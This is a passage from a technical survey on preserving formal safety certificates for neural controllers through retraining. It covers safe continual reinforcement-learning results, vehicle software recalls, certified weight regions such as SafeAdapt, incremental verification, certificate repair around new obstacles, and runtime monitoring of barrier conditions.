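| CPPO-PID (limits violations) | 577 | 0.24 | 18,057 | −0.62 | 1% |
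| Safe EWC (both) | 393 | 0.18 | 25,014 | 0.07 | 14% |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safety and memory are in fundamental tension. The CPO results fit this conclusion. CPO cut the cheetah's violations by 93% but forgot more than twice as much as PPO, and on the ant its forgetting was 0.30, compared with 0.02 for PPO. But CPPO-PID cut the cheetah's violations almost as much as CPO and forgot no more than PPO, so the tension seems to depend on the method. Safe EWC, which subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, had fewer violations and less forgetting than PPO on the cheetah. On the arm, however, it completed only 14% of its tasks, and an arm that seldom reaches its goal may also have fewer chances to knock over the mug.

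Violations tended to rise just after a task changed, even though the safety limits stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped when the arm first switched from the faucet task to the button task, and again when the button task returned later. The first jump could reflect an unfamiliar task, but the second suggests that the policy had lost some of the safe behavior it had learned on the button task.

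Another combined method, CF-EWC, protects weights less strongly if they were associated with violations, so that unsafe behaviour is easier to unlearn. The cheetah still had 6,293 violations, only slightly fewer than the 6,423 under ordinary EWC. Preserving the weights that accompanied safe behaviour was therefore not enough to keep the behaviour safe.

The arm results are noisy, so small differences between methods mean little. PPO's average of 112,210, for example, has a standard deviation of 245,724 across five random seeds and all tasks. None of the eight methods had a certificate, and those that limit violations do so only on average. The experiments show how trained caution can fade during retraining, but they do not measure how long a proof remains valid.

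### Software updates that impaired vehicle safety

Software updates have damaged safety functions on cars already in use. The official US records are the recall reports that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). None of the recalled vehicles had a barrier certificate or comparable proof for the update to invalidate.

Tesla released one such update on October 23, 2021, to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could interrupt communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and could misjudge the velocity of other vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports and knew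 of no crashes. Within hours, it began to restore older software on affected cars or switch off their collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which left some cars without these functions until they received the fix. Tesla began sending the fix on October 25.

A Volvo update in 2025 was more dangerous because it could disable the brakes themselves. The first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025) traces the fault to brake software released on April 25. If a driver coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds in certain modes without touching the brake pedal, pressing it afterwards could have no effect. The later version of the report covers 11,469 cars and lists three accidents without injuries. Volvo received the first complaint on May 13 but did not reproduce the fault until June 11. According to an NHTSA warning to owners, Volvo had sent out the faulty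 software as a recall remedy to repair rear-view cameras.

Waymo's recall of its driverless taxis is the closest of the three to a policy update that undermines an existing safeguard. The taxis already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, left that feature unchanged but altered how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the taxi drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out or its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions. An action filter also relies on predictions, so retraining its prediction model could make it fail in a similar way.

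Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025, but how well it worked is unclear. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That count alone does not show the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry.

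## Can safe updates be limited in advance?

The margin formula limits how far a policy's actions may move, but training changes a network's weights, and a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the actions. One solution is to certify a region of weights instead of a single network. If every policy in the region is safe, training can move the weights anywhere inside it without another safety check.

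The cart's policy, u = −wx, has one weight, w = 2. If retraining changes w by at most 0.9, the steering changes by at most 0.9 at every position between −1 and 1, which is within the limit from the margin formula. The certificate remains valid for every w from 1.1 to 2.9. (The exact range is much wider, from about 0.95 to 19.05, but a region centred on 2 can extend only as far as the nearer edge.) To keep w between 1.1 and 2.9, the engineer *clips* it after every training step. For example, if a step takes w to 0.5, clipping resets it to 1.1.

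### Penalties and hard limits

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the methods that Coursey and colleagues tested, discourages changes to the weights but does not forbid them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. While the network learns a new task, training minimises

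new-task loss + Σ (k/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value after the old task, and k sets the overall stiffness. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when that weight moves. Weights that matter to the old task therefore get stiff springs, and the others can move almost freely. In a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, this kept the errors on old tasks low, whereas ordinary training soon forgot them.

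EWC does not guarantee safety, because a steep enough loss on the new task can overcome a penalty of any strength. Suppose the cart's penalty is 0.5(w − 2)², and the new task favours gentle steering, so that its loss falls by 1.5 for each unit decrease in w. Training then settles at w = 0.5, where the step condition fails beyond position 0.83. A stronger penalty would have prevented this, but the engineer would have to know in advance how steep the new task's loss will be. Clipping keeps w at 1.1 or above regardless of that steepness.

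### Bounding a network over a box of weights

For a network with thousands of weights, the region is usually a *box*, which gives each weight its own interval. Certifying the box means proving that every network inside it is safe. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that no efficient exact method is likely to exist for ReLU networks in general. Even for very narrow boxes, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Ordinary verification varies only the inputs, so the network multiplies unknowns by fixed weights. If the weights vary too, the network multiplies unknowns by each other. The proof uses networks that apply the same stored weight in two places, as image-recognition networks commonly do. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard without such sharing.

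Practical methods therefore compute bounds that are sound but may be too pessimistic. The simplest, *interval bound propagation*, passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Consider a policy that, in one particular state, chooses between a safe and an unsafe action by taking the one with the higher score. Its only hidden neuron multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2. The safe action's score is 1 times the neuron's value and the unsafe action's score is 0.5 times that value, so the scores are 2 and 1. If each of the three weights may change by up to 0.1, then

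- the hidden value lies between 1.9 and 2.1;
- the safe score lies between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31;
- the unsafe score lies between 0.4 × 1.9 = 0.76 and 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26.

The safe action's lowest possible score is higher than the unsafe action's highest possible score, so every network in the box takes the safe action. The calculation is similar for large networks and takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once, according to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025).

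If the weights may change by up to 0.2, the safe score could be as low as 1.44 and the unsafe score as high as 1.54, so the check fails. Yet every network in this larger box is safe, because both scores are multiples of the same hidden value, and the safe action's multiplier is at least 0.8 while the other is at most 0.7. Interval bounds are calculated separately for each score, so they combine a low hidden value for one with a high hidden value for the other. They certify changes of up to about 0.18, although the true limit is 0.25. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the certified boxes for deep networks tend to be small.

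A box also leaves out many safe networks, even when the bounds are exact. Suppose training could set the two scores directly, starting from 2 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one. In a box of half-width a, the safe score may fall to 2 − a while the unsafe score rises to 1 + a, so the largest certified box has a half-width just under 0.5. Scores of 10 and 5 also select the safe action, but they are far outside the box, so clipping would prevent training from reaching them.

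### How SafeAdapt limits a policy's weights

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this approach to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its method, SafeAdapt, starts from a policy that is safe on an old task and lets it learn a new task while staying safe on the old one. It works only when the number of states and actions is finite.

The engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A program uses the rule to list the safe actions in every *critical* state, which is a state with at least one unsafe action. Each critical state must also have at least one safe action. A policy that always chooses from the list never enters an unsafe state, so the proof doesn't need a barrier function. It doesn't need a full model of the dynamics either, but the labels must be correct.

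The program then searches for a large box of weights in which every policy follows the list. The policy network gives each action a probability, and the deployed policy always takes the most probable action. The safety score of a critical state is the total probability of its safe actions. SafeAdapt requires this score to stay above M/(1 + M) in every critical state, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any one such state.

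This is enough because if a state has M safe actions with a total probability above M/(1 + M), at least one of them must have a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action must be safe. In states with fewer than M safe actions, the threshold is stricter than necessary. A simple majority would not be enough, because two safe actions with probabilities of 38% and 23% total 61%, but an unsafe action with 39% would be the most probable. With M = 2, the threshold is two thirds, which rules this case out. It also rejects some safe policies, such as one that gives its two safe actions 45% and 15% and the unsafe one 40%.

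An optimiser widens a box around the old weights while interval bound propagation computes a lower bound on the safety score in each critical state. The program keeps a box only if the lowest of these bounds is above the threshold. If the old policy fails this test, no box can pass, because every box contains the old weights. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that the program clips the weights back into the box after every step.

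### Results on a frozen lake

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The old and new tasks had holes in different places, and the policy's input identified the task. The table shows averages over ten random seeds on a 4 × 4 grid. All three update methods started from the same kind of safe policy, which earned a reward of 1.00 on the old task and 0.00 on the new one.

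| Update method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After unconstrained fine-tuning, the policy still made safe choices in 88% of critical states, but only one seed in ten produced a safe run, because one wrong choice on the agent's path is enough to end a run. EWC produced safe runs for six seeds in ten. Its listed settings include only one penalty strength, 5,000. A stronger penalty might have kept more of the safe behaviour, but still without a guarantee. SafeAdapt lost no performance on the new task. Its reward of 0.90 on the old task shows that the guarantee covers safety but not performance, since a policy can avoid every hole and never reach the goal.

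In a second game, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After unconstrained fine-tuning or EWC, the policies chose safe actions in only 93% of the old task's critical states. All of their runs were still safe because, like the cart with an error of 1.2, they did not reach the states where they would have acted unsafely. SafeAdapt therefore added a safety guarantee but did not reduce accidents. Its new-task reward of 0.96 matched that of unconstrained fine-tuning, while EWC reached 0.86.

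On a separate series of Frozen Lake maps, SafeAdapt kept every critical state safe at all three sizes (4 × 4, 6 × 6 and 8 × 8). Its reward on the new task was 1.00 on the two smaller maps and 0.88 on the largest, where the other methods reached 1.00. All the maps used the same network design and training settings, so a larger network might have let SafeAdapt match the other methods' reward. But on the 8 × 8 map, only 12% of EWC's runs on the old task were safe, and no runs were safe after unconstrained fine-tuning.

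### What the guarantee does not cover

The largest of these maps has only 64 squares, so a program can easily list every critical state. Like grid checks, listing them becomes impractical for machines with many state variables, and a real machine's variables are continuous. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

The policy must also act greedily, always taking its most probable action. Many policies instead sample actions according to their probabilities, especially during training. If M is 1, a certified policy may still assign almost half of the probability to unsafe actions, so sampling could soon lead to an accident.

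The guarantee applies only to the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new task's holes, both while it is learning and afterwards. The old task must also stay unchanged after the program makes its list, because a new hole would make the list wrong, just as a crate inside the cart's safe set invalidates its barrier function. Finally, the box may contain no policy that performs well on the new task.

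An action filter has fewer of these restrictions because the policy behind it can change freely, but the filter has to run whenever the machine does. A policy trained with SafeAdapt doesn't need a filter on the old task.

### Larger networks and longer series of updates

Each further task needs its own box, and the weights have to stay in all the boxes at once. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, nest each new box inside the previous one. They studied image classifiers and aimed to preserve accuracy. In one experiment, a network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, and a box chosen to preserve at least 95% of that accuracy guaranteed about 90.5% through all later training. The guarantee holds for the training images but not necessarily for new ones, and it can be far below the actual accuracy. When the box guaranteed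 only 5% of the first-task accuracy, the network still stayed above 90%.

Nested boxes can only shrink, so after enough updates the network may have no room left to learn. In the longest test by Wołczyk and colleagues, the network could still learn new tasks at the end of a 20-task series, but they warn that longer series or deeper networks might use up the remaining space.

SafeAdapt's method of finding boxes comes from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who discovered that the largest box is often not the most useful. Their optimiser gained volume by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while it almost froze the weights that the next task needed. They therefore save several boxes during optimisation and choose among them later. Using a small sample of data from the next task helps much more, because it shows which weights need wider intervals. In a digit-recognition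 test, this raised accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73%.

The certified intervals are narrowest in a network's early layers because a change there passes through every later layer, and the bounds grow looser at each one, so the early layers of a deep network may be practically frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also applied the method to language models, but they left the models unchanged and certified only a single linear layer that classified the models' outputs.

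Unlike SafeAdapt, which checks every critical state, these classifier guarantees rely on a sample of examples. To extend them to new examples from the same source, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.2 percentage points. It is valid only if those examples were not used to choose the box, for the same reason that engineers cannot keep testing new policies on old data.

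### Protecting the steps of a proof

*Certified continual learning* protects the intermediate steps of a proof instead of a region of weights. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, start with a verifier's proof that a network has a property for a given set of inputs. The proof assigns an interval to every neuron. If the neurons in one layer are within their intervals, those in the next layer must be too, and the intervals of the final layer imply the property. After an update, a program can check each step separately.

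To make the proof more likely to survive retraining, the program generates a few extra training examples from the inputs that the proof covers and labels them with the old network's answers. It also adds a penalty when such an input pushes a neuron out of its interval. Like EWC, this penalty guarantees nothing, so the program checks the proof after each pass through the training data. If a step of the proof has failed, the program tries to verify the property from scratch.

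If that fails too, the program tries to repair the network by changing its biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. Suppose a neuron's interval is 0 to 3, and after retraining its weighted input ranges from 1 to 3. Any bias between −1 and 0 keeps the neuron in its interval, and the program picks the midpoint, −0.5. If the weighted input spanned more than 3 units, no bias would work, and the program would try to widen the interval as far as the property allows.

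Pham and Sun tested four kinds of network. The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the property was that they would never advise "no conflict" in certain encounters. For the digit and object classifiers, the properties were that the answer for each of 25 chosen images would stay the same if the image changed slightly. The last network predicted income from census data, and the properties were that its answer for each of ten people would not depend on their recorded gender. The table shows how many of these properties held after retraining on new data.

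| Network | Properties before | Ordinary retraining | With extra examples only | Certified continual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Objects (CIFAR10) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The full method preserved every property and added little to the training time. For the object classifier, it added 31 seconds to about seven and a half minutes. But the extra examples alone preserved all but one property, and only one ACAS Xu network needed its biases repaired, which reduced its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the repair step would work after a more damaging update.

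Preserving the properties sometimes reduced accuracy more. When the object classifier could also train on a fifth of its original data, ordinary retraining reached 46.8% accuracy but preserved only 4 of the 25 properties, while certified continual learning preserved all 25 and reached 39.8%.

A network can also keep its certificates while losing most of its abilities. In another test, a classifier first learned the digits 0 and 1, then two more digits in each of four rounds. All 25 of its original properties still held after the last round. It recognised 64% of zeros and 78% of ones, but none of the digits from 2 to 7, because no certificate or extra example covered them.

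SafeAdapt guarantees before training begins that every update in the box will be safe, whereas certified continual learning checks only after training whether the proof still holds. The program discards any certificate it can't repair, in which case Pham and Sun advise training a new network from scratch.

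## Can an old proof be reused or repaired after an update?

Engineers can also let training change the weights freely and decide afterwards whether to deploy the result. A verifier checks the certificate's conditions for the new weights, and the old policy stays in use unless the new one passes. This *acceptance gate* removes the need for a certified region of weights, but every update then needs its own proof. Some methods make the new proof take less computation than the first, and others salvage or repair a certificate that fails the check.

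### The acceptance gate

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, describe a gate for controllers that calculate an action u from a measurement y in two steps:

- η = φ(Wη + Uy + b)
- u = Ky + Vη + d

Here φ is an activation function such as ReLU, η is a list of hidden values, and the remaining letters stand for weights. The controller is *implicit* because η appears on both sides of the first equation, so the controller must solve for it. Ordinary layered networks are a special case. The equation has exactly one solution if the absolute values in each row of W add up to less than 1, and the training program enforces such a limit after every step. Like SafeAdapt's clipping, this pulls the weights back into a permitted region, but the region only ensures that the controller has a well-defined output, not that the machine is stable.

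The gate tests for stability after training by holding the weights fixed and searching for a quadratic Lyapunov function that proves the machine settles at its target. For machines with linear dynamics, this search is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well, but searching for the weights and the certificate together is not convex. If the solver finds no certificate, the engineers can retrain with a penalty on the remaining violation, change the architecture, or start from a linear controller that already has a certificate.

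The guarantee does not depend on how anyone found the weights, because the condition that the solver checks contains only the machine's equations, the weights and the certificate. In the paper's fully certified example, Calafiore and El Ghaoui specified the weights directly, without training. Engineers can therefore reuse a sound verifier freely, which they cannot do with a fixed set of test states. Even if they try a thousand policies or train against the verifier, any policy that passes is still certified.

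A good controller may still fail the gate's check, as the cart's would with a steering error of 1.2. In the certified example, the next state is 1.2x + u, and the certificate bounds the total running cost at 1.30 times the square of the starting state. If the engineers required a bound below 1.30, the gate would reject this controller, even though the true figure is 1.07. These certificates cover stability and cost, not barrier conditions, but the same reasoning applies to any condition that a sound verifier can check.

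### Reusing the steps of an old proof

Finding a new certificate is easy for a linear system, but verifying a neural barrier function can take many minutes. A team that retrains its policy daily would have to repeat that work each time. A fine-tuned network usually behaves much like its predecessor, so parts of the old proof may still apply.

Cheng and Yan reuse three kinds of intermediate result. The first is a *state abstraction*, a set for each layer that contains every value the layer can produce, like Pham and Sun's neuron intervals. As in Pham and Sun's method, a program checks each layer of the fine-tuned network separately, and the checks can run in parallel. If one fails, the program can ignore the set between two layers and check both layers together. This combined check is harder to solve but may succeed where the single-layer check failed.

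The same sets help when the network stays unchanged but has to handle a wider range of inputs. In one example, two inputs that ranged from −1 to 1 may now go up to 1.1. The old proof covered values up to 12 for one neuron, and interval arithmetic now gives an upper limit of 12.4, so the proof seems to fail. But an exact calculation over just the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies and the program doesn't have to examine the later layers.

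The second reusable result is the network's Lipschitz constant. If it is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, each new output lies within 2 of an old one. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, which is within a safe range of −10 to 10. The third is a *network abstraction*, a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the fine-tuned network reduces to the same simpler network, the old proof covers it too.

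Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed a lane using a camera and a neural network. In the best case, the second proof took 0.16% as long as the first. Savings of this size require the old intermediate results to hold for the new network.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that works with verifiers that split a hard problem into cases. IVAN reuses the verifier's earlier decisions about which splits to make, rather than its results. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. A verifier that covers both possibilities at once gets a loose bound, but it can tighten the bound by treating them as separate cases and splitting those again if necessary. Much of the work is finding out which splits help.

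IVAN records the splits from the first proof and starts the second proof from the final cases they produced. It also removes splits that barely improved the bounds. In the paper's small worked example, a verifier calculates nine bounds when it starts from scratch, five when it starts from the old final cases, and three when it also removes an unhelpful split.

This shortcut cannot make the verifier accept a false property. A neuron's input is either negative or not, so the recorded cases cover every possibility for any network with the same architecture. If the update changed the network too much for the old cases to suffice, the verifier splits them further, which takes some extra time. The average speed-up was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a maximum of 43. A speed-up of 2.4 times cuts an hour's verification to 25 minutes,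 which is useful but probably not enough to make verification routine.

Both methods prove that a network's outputs stay within limits for a given set of inputs. The step condition of a barrier certificate also contains the dynamics, so a verifier must bound more. The method of Vertovec and colleagues already splits the state space, and it could presumably start from an old partition in the same way.

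### Salvaging a weaker guarantee

When part of the surroundings changes in an unknown way, a probabilistic certificate may still guarantee safety, but with a lower probability. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to calculate that probability without retraining anything. They consider a robot on a slippery floor, which makes its movements partly random. The robot has to reach a target without entering an unsafe state.

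The certificate C is never negative, is at most 1 on the starting states, and is at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe ones, where ρ is the guaranteed probability of success. Its expected value falls at every step until the robot reaches the target or a state where C is at least 1/(1 − ρ). A gambler who starts with one coin and plays fair games has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten coins, and by the same reasoning the robot has at most a 1 − ρ chance of ever reaching a state where C is that high. For a guarantee of 0.88, C must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, on the unsafe states.

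Now suppose that someone spills water in one room, and nobody knows how the robot will move there. VeRecycle treats entering that room as a failure. If m is the lowest value of C in the room, the robot enters it with probability at most 1/m, so the new guarantee is

ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

In the paper's warehouse example, the guarantee for moving between two other rooms falls from 0.88 to 0.70, which corresponds to an m of about 3.3. The guarantee would not change if m were 8.3 or more, and no useful guarantee would remain if m were 1 or less. Lutz and colleagues prove that this certificate cannot support a better guarantee without more information about the change, because the robot might get stuck in the room permanently.

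The calculation needs only a lower bound on C in the affected room, which interval bound propagation supplies. Full recertification averaged 919 seconds, and this calculation took about a thousandth of that time. VeRecycle's guarantees were often better too. Where the original certificate was tight, they averaged 0.65, compared with 0.53 for certificates trained from scratch. Where the original was loose, a slower method that refined the old certificate could recover a stronger guarantee.

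Robots that combine several policies can also choose a new route. In the warehouse, the robot's planned path led through the wet room, so its guarantee fell to zero. VeRecycle recalculated the guarantee for each move between rooms, and a shortest-path program found a detour with guarantees of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, which multiply to about 0.34 for the whole route. That is a weak guarantee for a real machine, but it required no new policy or certificate.

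VeRecycle requires the engineer to know where the change is. A retrained policy may act differently in every state, including the starting states, where C is at most 1, and the formula then gives no guarantee.

### Making a changed machine behave like the old one

If the machine itself has changed, another option is to keep the certificate and find new actions that reproduce the old motion. Suppose a slippery floor halves the effect of the cart's steering, so that next x = x + 0.05u. At x = 0.5 on a dry floor, the original policy uses u = −1 and moves the cart to 0.4. On the slippery floor, the cart needs u = −2 to reach the same point. The policy u = −4x makes this correction at every position, so the cart moves exactly as before and the old proof still applies.

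In *Transfer of Safety Controllers Through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024) train a neural network to find such actions. For each state on a grid, a simulator of the old machine computes the next state under the old controller. The network learns which action takes the changed machine to the same next state. Only the step condition needs rechecking. By the margin formula, it still holds if L_B times the largest difference between the two machines' next states is no more than the margin. Training continues until the largest error on the grid, plus a Lipschitz allowance for the states between grid points, meets this requirement.

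This learning was much faster than computing a new certificate and controller in all three simulations. It took 3 minutes instead of 120 for a longer and heavier pendulum, 1.5 minutes instead of 30 for an altered electric motor, and 2 minutes instead of 360 for a drone. The drone's controls had been reversed, so the old controller would have steered it into the unsafe set, much like the model with backwards steering described earlier. Here the network learned to reverse the commands.

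However, the proof by Nadali and colleagues has a flaw. It obtains the margin by requiring B to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step, which is impossible for a machine that stays in a bounded region for ever, because B would have to fall without limit. A certificate with λ below 1, like the cart's, can have a margin without B falling for ever, and the rest of the proof then works. The method also needs reliable Lipschitz constants, and training may never meet the requirement, for instance if the changed machine's motors are too weak to reproduce the old motion.

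*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli et al., 2026) transfers a control barrier function instead of a controller. It uses a *simulation function* to bound how far the motions of two systems can drift apart, and adds a margin to cover the difference. The result filters actions on the second system, which can have a different number of state variables from the first.

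### Repairing the cart's certificate

Sometimes a small change to the certificate is enough. With a constant steering error of 1.5, the cart's next position is 0.8x + 0.15, and it settles at 0.75, just outside the old certified set. B(x) = x² − 0.6 with λ = 0.8 proves that it is safe:

- on the starting states, B is at most 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35;
- on the unsafe states, B is greater than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4;
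- after one step, B is below λB(x) by 0.16(x − 0.75)² + 0.0075, which is positive for every x.

The new certified set is |x| ≤ √0.6, or about 0.775, which includes the resting position. The repair had to change both the constant and λ. With the old constant of 0.5, B would be positive at 0.75, and with the old λ of 0.64, the step condition would fail beyond 0.81.

The repaired certificate can tolerate only a small further update. Its smallest step margin is 0.0075, so by the margin formula it tolerates a further steering change of about 0.04, compared with 0.9 for the original certificate. Replacing 0.6 with 0.9 in the repair would raise the step margin to 0.0675 and the tolerance to about 0.34, but it would reduce the separation margin from 0.4 to 0.1. An engineer might therefore prefer 0.9 if they expect more retraining, or 0.6 if they expect new obstacles near the edge.

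The repair changed one constant and kept the shape of B. In a neural certificate, the corresponding change is to the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs. If the earlier layers and λ are fixed, each barrier condition at a given state is a linear inequality in the last layer's weights. Solving a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem, can then find suitable weights or show that none exist.

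### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Lv and colleagues use this idea when a new obstacle appears after deployment. They draw a box, called the repair region, around the obstacle and leave the policy and the certificate unchanged outside it. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle between positions 2 and 3 gets a repair region from 0 to 5. Inside the box, the program tries up to three repairs, in order of increasing computation.

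1. *Last-layer repair.* The program takes an existing certificate, shifts and stretches the box to match the region that certificate was made for, and solves a linear program for new last-layer weights. It checks the conditions at grid points with a Lipschitz margin, so a solution with no violations is valid throughout the box.
2. *Joint policy repair.* If some violation remains, the program adjusts the policy inside the box to reduce it, and solves the linear program again after each adjustment.
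3. *Local retraining.* If that takes too long, the program trains a new policy and a new certificate for the box alone.

A valid certificate inside the box and another outside do not by themselves make the whole system safe. The new policy might steer around the obstacle and leave the box at a state where the old certificate is positive, and the old proof would not cover what happens next. The program therefore calculates which states the system can enter and leave the box from, and checks two border conditions:

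- on the way in, the highest value of the new certificate just after the crossing is at most λ times the lowest value of the old one just before it;
- on the way out, the highest value of the old certificate just after the crossing is at most λ′ times the lowest value of the new one just before it, where λ′ is the constant used inside the box.

The program may first multiply the new certificate by any positive number, which does not affect its validity. These conditions extend the step condition across the border, but for safety it would be enough for the certificate that applies after each crossing to be at most 0. The check may therefore reject some safe repairs.

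### How well the repairs worked

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, including the standard "mountain car" and pendulum problems, and added five obstacles to each, one after another. The method restored a valid certificate in all 20 cases. Fifteen needed only the linear program, three needed joint policy repair, and two needed local retraining. Half of the repairs took less than 30 seconds. Retraining the whole policy and certificate succeeded within the two-hour limit in only three cases, each involving a task's first obstacle.

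| Task | First obstacle: full retraining | First obstacle: local repair | Repair that succeeded | Later obstacles: local repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | joint policy repair | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | joint policy repair | 11–54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | local retraining | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | local retraining | 83–86 s |

The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times covers only the three cases in which full retraining worked. The speed-ups in those cases were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times, so the average is a poor guide to the speed-up on a new task. The failures of full retraining may be more informative. Raising the learning rate did not help, since every run failed at ten or a hundred times the original rate.

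Later repairs were faster mainly because they started from the previous local repair. On the mountain car and the pendulum, neither of the first two methods could adapt the original certificate to any of the five obstacles. Once local retraining had produced a certificate for the first obstacle, the linear program could adapt that certificate to the other four. Repair also depended on the size of the box. At 0.6 times the default margin around the obstacle, repair failed on all four tasks, and at 1.4 times, the linear program alone was no longer enough on any of them.

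After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned on average 16.2% less reward than the original policy. An alternative is to keep the old policy and add a *shield*, which works much like an action filter. Over 200 runs of task B1 with three obstacles, the shield took 573 seconds of computation and 97% of runs succeeded, while local repair took 96 seconds and every run succeeded. A shield may still be better for an obstacle that soon disappears, because a repair is worthwhile only over many runs.

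These results all concern new obstacles. The machine's dynamics stayed the same, and the policy changed only where the method changed it, so the old step condition still held outside the box. Fine-tuning can change a policy's actions in every state, so the old condition may no longer hold there.

Local repair might still help after some fine-tuning. The cart's steering error of 1.5 affects every position, but the old step condition fails only beyond 0.66. A verifier could find the regions where a fine-tuned policy breaks the conditions, and the program could then repair only those regions. Lv and colleagues did not test this, and it would save little work if the violations were scattered across the state space. It would also require searching the whole state space after each update, unlike repairs that respond to violations observed at runtime.

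## Can a certificate be checked and renewed while the system runs?

The repairs described so far start from a known change, such as a new obstacle or a freshly trained policy. During operation, changes often happen without warning. The wind picks up, a motor wears, or a retrained policy reaches a state that nobody tested, and the machine keeps relying on a certificate that is no longer valid. Detecting that a certificate is invalid is a separate problem from computing a new one. A monitor can often check a certificate within milliseconds, but computing a new one may take minutes, and the machine has to stay safe in the meantime.

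### Monitoring the conditions

The simplest monitor checks the barrier conditions at each state the machine visits. Suppose an update gives the cart a constant steering error of 2.5. In its first step, the cart moves from 0.5 to 0.65, and B rises from −0.25 to about −0.08. The step condition allows at most 0.64 × (−0.25) = −0.16, so this step shows that the certificate is invalid. The cart becomes unsafe only at its fifth step, so a monitor that checked only for unsafe positions would give no warning before then. With an error of 1.5, the same check raises an alarm at the sixth step, although the cart settles safely at 0.75.

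In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) use such alarms to collect training data. They assume that engineers can run the system but don't know its equations, so no verifier can check the certificate everywhere. Their monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds, uses two successive observations to estimate how fast B is changing, and records each state that is unsafe or violates a certificate condition. A learner then retrains the policy and the certificate on the recorded states, with the same kind of penalties as in the original training. A predictive version also estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state or violate a condition if it accelerated as hard as possible, so it can raise alarms earlier.

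They tested both versions on a simulated delivery drone that flies among 1,024 other drones. They used the monitors on 1,000 runs, and the table shows how the drone behaved in 50 further runs after one repair. The safety rate is the share of time the drone spent outside the unsafe set.

| What the monitor recorded | Recorded violations | Safety rate | Time inside the certified set | Time the rate condition held |
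|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate violations too | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
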